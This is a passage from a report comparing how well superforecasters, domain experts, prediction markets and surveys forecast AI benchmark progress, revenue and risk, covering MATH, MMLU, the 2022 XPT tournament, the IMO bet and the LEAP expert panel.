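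Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Six leading language models had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. He chose a lower figure because some progress might come from work aimed specifically at mathematics. His median forecast was 71%, which he raised to 73% after seeing that the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 74%.

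For MMLU, he noticed that Chinchilla held the overall record but Minerva was far better on science and mathematics, which make up a third of the subjects. A model that matched the better of the two in every subject would score about 74%. He added likely improvements and reached a median forecast of 82%, close to the Metaculus figure.

| Forecast for June 2023, made in July 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
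| Steinhardt (median) | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus (median) | 74% | about 82% |
| Hypermind (median) | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| No-change baseline | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Steinhardt judged in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had and that Hypermind had done worst. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, with a fairly narrow distribution that included the result. The MMLU result was far outside their distribution for the second year running, even though they could revise their forecasts until mid-August and Steinhardt had said publicly that their median looked too low.

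*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported that a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 had solved 78.2% of the MATH problems. The system used a second model to pick the best of many solutions, and that model's training data included 4,500 problems from the MATH test set. The contest rules forbade training on test problems, so GPT-4's score without the second model, 69.6%, counted instead. If 78.2% had counted, Steinhardt's median would have been five points too low instead of three too high, and Hypermind's error would have grown from about 6 points to 14.

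### Knowledge, method or luck

The second round was easier to forecast. Minerva's score of 50% on MATH was public by July 2022, and a score of 50% can't rise by more than 50 points. The error from predicting no change on MATH fell from 43.4 points in the first round to 19.3 in the second. But the Hypermind forecasters' error in 2021 was only about 13% lower than that round's no-change error, while Steinhardt's in the second round was 82% lower, so the easier question does not fully explain the difference.

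Method seems to have mattered most on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had access to the same published results as everyone else, but their median forecast for the following June was below what a lab could probably have scored by combining two existing models. Someone who reads machine learning papers for a living is more likely to notice this, but working it out took only two tables of scores and some arithmetic. The Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, made about the same forecast as Steinhardt. The matching Metaculus question on MATH, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), had drawn only 60 forecasters by the time it closed in 2025, so a bigger crowd doesn't explain Metaculus' success.

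Steinhardt reviewed his reasoning and found that he had correctly listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that a new model would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He guessed that about 8 points of the gain came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions, whereas he had been thinking mainly of better prompts. Raising his median from 71% towards the Metaculus figure had made it slightly less accurate.

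Two questions are too few to rule out luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both results land in the middle half of their distributions only one time in four, so Steinhardt's percentiles were slightly better than expected from good calibration alone. The MATH result also depended on OpenAI releasing GPT-4 and someone adapting it to mathematics within the year, and even in hindsight Steinhardt didn't think it was obvious that both would happen.

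By 2023 he had dropped his view that his fellow practitioners were worse than forecasters at predicting AI progress. He had based that view on hallway conversations, but in a 2022 tournament with formal forecasts on the same two benchmarks, AI specialists seemed to him to do better than superforecasters. He suggested that people who agree to register forecasts may be the ones most likely to be right, and that they think harder when their forecasts are recorded. Either would mean that a researcher's offhand remark is a poor guide to what the same researcher would forecast after an hour's work.

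Public contests also lose some of the best-informed practitioners, leaving the forecasting to colleagues who know less. One participant on Hypermind wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another commenter thought prediction markets should welcome such knowledge, but a third replied that using it would break a promise to the company that shared it.

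Both groups' longer-range forecasts were too low, Hypermind's by much more than Metaculus's. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters expected 52% accuracy on MATH by mid-2025. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for the same date was 88%. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

### Progress that forecasters overestimated

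MATH and MMLU were new benchmarks on which models did badly. In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one commenter warned against concluding too much from these two benchmarks, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that its forecasters expected too much progress.

An Open Philanthropy (2023) review of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes helps reconcile these findings. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Across all the questions, these errors cancelled out, leaving no sign of overall bias.

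One interpretation is that AI systems improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while their effects elsewhere lag behind. The reviewer was wary of this interpretation. Some questions about computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

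The tournament's forecasts were only a little better than chance. Metaculus scores them on a logarithmic scale where higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. An earlier series of AI questions, answered by a mix of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77. The higher score may mean that specialists help, but the series had only 11 questions of this type, and they may have been easier.

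## Superforecasters against domain experts in the 2022 tournament

Steinhardt changed his mind about AI specialists because of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and disease, and spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2025 the institute scored the first questions to reach their deadlines. The experts had forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters, but the two groups tied across all subjects combined.

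### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, gives these figures, and the tournament's full report also counts 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two numbers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there cannot have been only 80.

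The superforecasters had earned the label in the Good Judgment Project or finished near the top of later contests run by its successor company. To find experts, the organisers contacted research labs, university departments and groups working on threats to humanity, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They chose 80 from several hundred applicants: 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

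Some of the 32 AI experts were practitioners, with strong publication records and jobs at leading labs, but others may not have been. The organisers recruited partly through groups that worry about AI. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement expect powerful AI soon. Any advantage the experts had on AI could therefore reflect either their knowledge or their prior beliefs.

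Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on this process, whereas the AI Impacts surveys take about fifteen minutes.

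The organisers could eventually score forecasts for 2024 against the facts, but the outcomes for 2100 would come too late to award prizes. For distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

### The AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the AI questions were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for high-school students. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

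The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The last two columns show how much worse the superforecasters' probability scores than the experts' when each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no event.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Brier gap | Logarithmic gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.30 | 1.24 |
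| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.12 | 1.32 |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, which is 14% worse. The logarithmic scores are −ln(0.086) = 2.45 for the experts and −ln(0.023) = 3.77 for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters' is 54% worse. Of the questions compared, this one has the smallest gap between the groups under the Brier rule but the largest under the logarithmic rule.

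Both groups' Brier scores were close to the maximum of 1, so they could not differ by much. The gap in logarithmic scores depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts had given the event 3.7 times as much. That ratio matters to anyone acting on the forecast. A bookmaker who believed the superforecasters would have offered odds of about 42 to 1 against an AI gold medal, and would have lost about four times as much on every pound staked as one who believed the experts and offered about 11 to 1.

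Both groups did far worse than a forecaster who always said 50%, who would have a Brier score of 0.25. Averaged over the four outcomes, the experts scored 0.58 and the superforecasters scored 0.82. Both groups also had a warning that Hypermind's forecasters lacked in 2021, because Google published Minerva's jump in performance on MATH near the start of the tournament and they could revise their forecasts until October 31.

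The four outcomes are weaker evidence than they look, because they aren't independent. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But the rapid improvement of language models drove all four. If they had been certain to happen together or not at all, only the probability of the least likely one would count, and the factor would be 3.7. The true factor is somewhere between the two. The institute also scored other indicators of AI progress, and the four it highlights may be the ones on which forecasters did worst.

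Chance affected the Olympiad result too. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A slightly different exam could have left the systems with silver and made the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast look sensible. This kind of chance doesn't explain the misses on the other three benchmarks, whose scores don't depend on one year's exam.

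Very few AI experts may also have answered the benchmark questions. Hadshar counts five and nine experts on two longer-range AI questions, compared with about thirty superforecasters. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, replacing one or two experts could have moved their median a lot.

### Why they expected slower progress

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar collected those about AI. Members supported forecasts of fast progress by citing the latest language models and the idea that larger models trained on more data would keep improving without new theory. They supported forecasts of slower progress by arguing that the current approach might hit a limit, that useful training data might run out, and that the last few per cent of a problem often takes most of the work.

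Several teams also used the outside view. One wrote that the predictions of AI experts and enthusiasts "have erred on the side of extreme optimism", and others mentioned Kurzweil's misses. This was a fair summary of the founders' forecasts, but by 2022 more recent evidence, including AlphaGo and the first year of Steinhardt's contest, pointed the other way.

The teams were mixed by the time they wrote these summaries, so it isn't clear which group made which argument. The mixing also gave the superforecasters months to hear the case for fast progress, but their final forecast on the Olympiad was 2.3%.

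Both groups also expected slow growth in the things that drive AI progress. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts (from all subjects, not just AI) expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over three years, spending would rise by 37% at the superforecasters' highest rate and more than double at Epoch's lowest.

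For improvements in algorithms, the superforecasters' range is roughly 23% to 58% a year and the experts' is 41% to 70%. Epoch's range is 62% to a factor of 4.5.

The forecasters rejected the spending trend, and one team cited an estimate that a training run would cost $200 billion by about 2024 if the trend since 2018 continued, which was more than the largest companies could pay. That is a good argument against the steepest extrapolation, but it doesn't justify forecasting growth of only 11%, since growth could slow a lot and still be much faster than that.

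### A tie over 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes. On these questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, the difference between the 50th percentile and roughly the 57th, which was not statistically significant.

A large gap on a few questions can easily disappear in an average. On the four AI outcomes, the experts' average Brier score was about 0.24 better than the superforecasters'. Averaged over all 38 questions, that lead shrinks to 0.025 per question, and the superforecasters could cancel it by scoring 0.028 better on each of the other 34. These numbers are only an illustration, because the institute measured accuracy on a different scale.

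Despite their failures on AI, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on two questions about climate technology, though both groups were much too optimistic. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

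The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, since the institute compared superforecasters with the experts on each subject. Both groups of experts may have expected faster progress because people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the AI experts may have scored better partly because their field happened to move fast. We can't tell from the benchmark results alone whether they had real insight.

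Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, also failed to beat either the no-change baseline or a simple trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. For example, if the question is whether a state will kill a thousand people with a biological weapon in the next two years, the no-change forecast is 0%, which gets a perfect score if nothing happens. A reasonable forecast of 2% scores very slightly worse.

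Most of the 38 questions weren't about benchmarks with rising scores, so we can't infer much about AI from the no-change baseline's success. Extending the trend is a stronger baseline for AI, but we can't tell from an average over all subjects whether it beat people on the AI questions.

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. The median was slightly more accurate than the no-change baseline but no more accurate than trend extrapolation. On most subjects, someone with a fixed budget would therefore gain more by asking many people than by choosing between the groups. On the AI benchmarks, taking the median couldn't have helped much, because both groups erred in the same direction.

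Superforecasters and domain experts tied, but a sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI, had already made numerical forecasts on the Olympiad question in November 2021. They were arguing about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps or fairly smoothly, and this was one of the few near-term questions they could find on which their theories led to different forecasts.

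In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano set out his and Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and what he would conclude from each result. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after going through ten years of exams and seeing that solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, without doing much research. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

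| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 1.83 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |

Christiano measured the stakes in bits, which is equivalent to using the logarithmic score with base 2. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so he earned one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome, 92% and 84%, were close. Yudkowsky could therefore have lost seven such bets, won the eighth, and come out about even.

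Yudkowsky, a theorist, had the best score of the four, but this is weak evidence that theorists forecast better, because he still thought the event was unlikely. He argued that nobody can see far enough ahead to rule such things out, which justifies a higher probability but is not a reason to expect success. Christiano isn't purely a theorist, because his work on language models makes him a practitioner, although he pointed out that he had never worked on theorem proving. He also warned beforehand that the bet was a poor test of extending trends, because this area had practically no trend to extend.

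One reader of Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would forecast above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. Nobody surveyed either group, but the tournament's 8.6% is closer to Christiano's guess. Another reader gave 30% on intuition. A new play-money prediction market stood at 58% until a single trader pushed it down to 40%, which the trader still considered too high. With so few people trading, the market's accuracy may have been luck.

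### Biologists and a virology test

For a later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They predicted when AI would reach various abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

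Most participants in both groups thought this would happen after 2030. But by April 2025, months after they answered, the institute and a partner organisation, SecureBio, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could do it.

More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and most had worked in a laboratory. Their subject knowledge evidently gave them no advantage in predicting when a language model would answer the test questions, though it should have helped them judge how hard the questions were for people. An expert in a test's subject can therefore be as far off as a generalist in forecasting AI performance on it. This result doesn't count against practitioners, because the experts were outsiders to AI in this report's sense.

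The late dates mattered because the same people were also estimating danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Most of them hadn't expected that until the next decade. Taken at face value, their answers meant that the 0.3% figure was out of date within months.

A more recent study by the institute found the opposite. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial then under way. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models from mid-2025. The forecasters predicted what share of each group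 would complete all three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant effect. The superforecasters came closest. The virologists did worst, even when forecasting results for the group without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it is at first. The samples were small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the researchers' simulated resamples.

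The two biology studies are consistent if AI can answer questions about laboratory work long before it can help a beginner complete it. The superforecasters predicted poorly what the model could do by itself, but predicted fairly well how much it would help someone working in a laboratory.

### Does general forecasting skill carry over to AI?

There is a reasonable argument that superforecasters' skill should carry over to AI. They know how to start from base rates, change their minds in small steps and avoid overconfidence, and none of that is specific to politics. They may also be less prone to groupthink than a community of specialists. In the tournament they matched experts on the experts' own subjects, which suggests that their skill extends beyond elections and wars.

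Hadshar is more cautious, noting little evidence that superforecasters are accurate on technical subjects such as AI, on long-range questions or on events unlike those they have practised on. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, says that earlier research shows skill in one subject doesn't necessarily transfer to another. The AI benchmark results fit that view, since the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four outcomes that all happened.

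A habit of expecting little change would be a more specific explanation, and it fits more of the results. The superforecasters predicted less technological change than the specialists did on the benchmarks, the Olympiad, hydrogen, carbon removal and the laboratory trial. They were more accurate than the specialists when change was slow and less accurate when it was fast. People who expect little change usually do well on questions about geopolitics over the next year, so the habit would help someone become a superforecaster but hurt them on a benchmark where scores rise twenty points a year. Nobody has tested this directly, and a few cases chosen after the outcomes were known could fit many explanations.

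In at least one later survey, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports on a survey that asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, a task the superforecasters knew from the inside. Their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. Both groups also gave inconsistent long-range forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though the later date allows thirty more years for it to happen. The superforecasters made the same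 mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

Discussion affected the two groups differently. Both forecast the date of "advanced AI", which was defined by four tests, including one that required fooling determined questioners for two hours. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters settled on 2060 and the AI experts on 2046. The superforecasters may have converged because they had worked out the answer or because they were reassuring one another.

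The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI experts at 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will beat the experts by less than 0.01 on the Brier score. If he has, they will trail by 0.15 on the Brier score and by 2.2 on the logarithmic score, the latter a wider gap than on any of the four outcomes of 2025.

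## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 from an open survey and an expert panel

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Two projects collected forecasts at the end of 2024 or later, when forecasters had two more years of rapid progress to learn from. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran an online survey that anyone could answer. The institute behind the 2022 tournament recruited a paid panel of eminent experts and put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

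### An open survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later. It found most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which published an analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes the respondents as pretty junior. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Some of that 73% may have worked on AI policy or safety without building anything, so the share of practitioners was probably lower.

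The respondents expected much faster progress than most researchers do. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research:

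- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.
- SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects.
- Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld tests simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems.

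| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. The median beat the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. Its largest error was 20 points, on Cybench, where assuming no change would have been off by 47. The margin was small only on SWE-Bench Verified, where the median was off by 7 points and the baseline by 9. The professional forecasters who predicted MATH scores in 2021 had barely beaten the no-change baseline.

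The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median answer was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high afterward. The combined forecast of 40% therefore includes both early answers that were much too low and later answers from people who had overreacted to o3.

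Two of the results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the test respondents made forecasts about was slightly different from the one used to score the models.

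A few dozen people explained their answers. On Cybench, many said only that the tasks looked hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others wrongly expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training hard for the test and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. A few people carelessly forecast RE-Bench scores above about 1.82, the highest average that the test's designers thought possible.

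Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and about 40% of them did. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified. But everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so this is much weaker evidence of good calibration than forecasts of hundreds of separate events would be.

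### Revenue, danger ratings and public concern

The same people were worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% ranges included it.

Part of this error came from the survey form, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure accounts for around 40% of the error. The rest came from respondents underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in one year.

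Respondents, however, overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up slightly from about 0.4% the year before. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for models acting on their own would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is 0.26, about what a forecaster who always said 50% would get. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before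 anyone could score it. Three ratings that a company gives itself are weak evidence. The largest error came from respondents' doubt that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. Biologists and superforecasters had similarly doubted that AI would soon match a team of virologists on a test.

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee accurate forecasts of revenue or public opinion. Respondents could extrapolate from past scores for most of the benchmarks, but had much less data on the other questions.

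### Did experience or short timelines help?

Epoch AI's analysis splits respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. It doesn't compare the scores of respondents with and without AI experience, which would be the most useful result for comparing practitioners with outsiders.

People who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy score on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected it later. Higher is better, and individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

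Someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting high benchmark scores, and vice versa. For example, a person who predicts rapid gains on every test may still think the tests measure little that matters for replacing workers. The date someone gives for human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to how well they will forecast next year's scores.

Some of the best individual forecasters were people who study AI progress without building the systems. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third out of the 421. Her next set of forecasts was less accurate. In January 2026, when the best model could manage software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours, she predicted that by December AI would succeed about half the time at 24-hour tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours by early March,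 one doubling short of her forecast with ten months left. She now thinks the forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test has few tasks that long.

### An expert panel with monthly questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with five or six new questions roughly every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted members whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they approached highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes.

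In the first three rounds, 339 experts answered at least once. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Most of the practitioners are among the computer scientists and industry staff, who make up 45% of the experts. The organisers give each of the four professions equal weight when they calculate the experts' overall forecast.

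The panel's experts are much more senior than AI Digest's respondents. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and ten are among the 200 most cited authors in AI. The median computer scientist on the panel has about 7,100 citations. Panelists also put in more effort than survey respondents usually do. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each round, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn about $167 a round, and the organisers add prizes for accuracy.

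The panel underrepresents employees of the top AI laboratories, who would have the most inside knowledge. They made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first round. Twenty of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28% of respondents compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers weighted the answers to adjust for both imbalances, and the main results hardly changed. However, if the laboratory staff who didn't reply knew more than their colleagues who did, weighting can't make up for that.

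### Computer scientists, economists and everyone else

From the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster or slower progress. They compared every pair of professions on each forecast, for 408 comparisons in total. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, about 20 would appear significant by chance if the professions held identical views.

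If computer scientists and economists give the same forecasts, neither group can turn out much more accurate than the other. But some groups had only 60 or 70 people, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. Those rounds were also mostly about adoption, investment and the use of AI in science, and practitioners have no obvious advantage in forecasting the first two.

The experts disagreed a great deal, but their professions were a poor guide to their forecasts. A quarter of them expect AI to assist with 9% or less of American working hours by 2030, and another quarter expect 30% or more. One panelist wrote that there was "wide consensus" on how fast AI was developing, while another called the organisers' scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". Murphy and colleagues calculate that differences between experts account for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty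 accounts for the rest.

Superforecasters differed from the experts more than the professions differed from one another. They expected less progress than the experts on 26% of the 68 forecasts and more on 4%, with no clear difference on the rest. Superforecasters also tended to expect less progress than experts in the 2022 tournament. In one exception among the newer forecasts, the superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. Members of the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

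By spring 2026 the gap between superforecasters and experts had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, as one would expect if they had started too low and responded to the evidence, but nobody can say before 2040 which group was closer.

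Some of the panel's questions can be answered only by the panel itself. One asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The experts' average answer was 23%, which the organisers at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two differ because a person who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the other panelists to call it rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, objected to the wording, and the institute revised both the post and its report.

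The panel's question about artificial general intelligence similarly depends on when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

### Hard programming problems

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

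The institute's summary does not list medians for the other two groups. Benjamin Todd, a panelist, forecast 23% for the end of 2026 and says this was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, so all three were too low. However, a quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030.

The size of the miss depends on very few problems, because the hard section that GPT-5.2 attempted, from the third quarter of 2025, had only 15. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the panel made its forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved just one problem, and together they had solved three. A score of 14% would be about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If a model's true success rate is a third, luck alone will typically shift its score on 15 problems by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

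The question also counts the best score on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets. If a later set is harder and models score only 20% on it, the answer will still be at least 33%. A forecaster thinking about AI's general ability would tend to guess too low, because only the highest score counts. This explains part of the error, but it hardly explains a forecast that AI would need five years to reach a score it reached in a few weeks.

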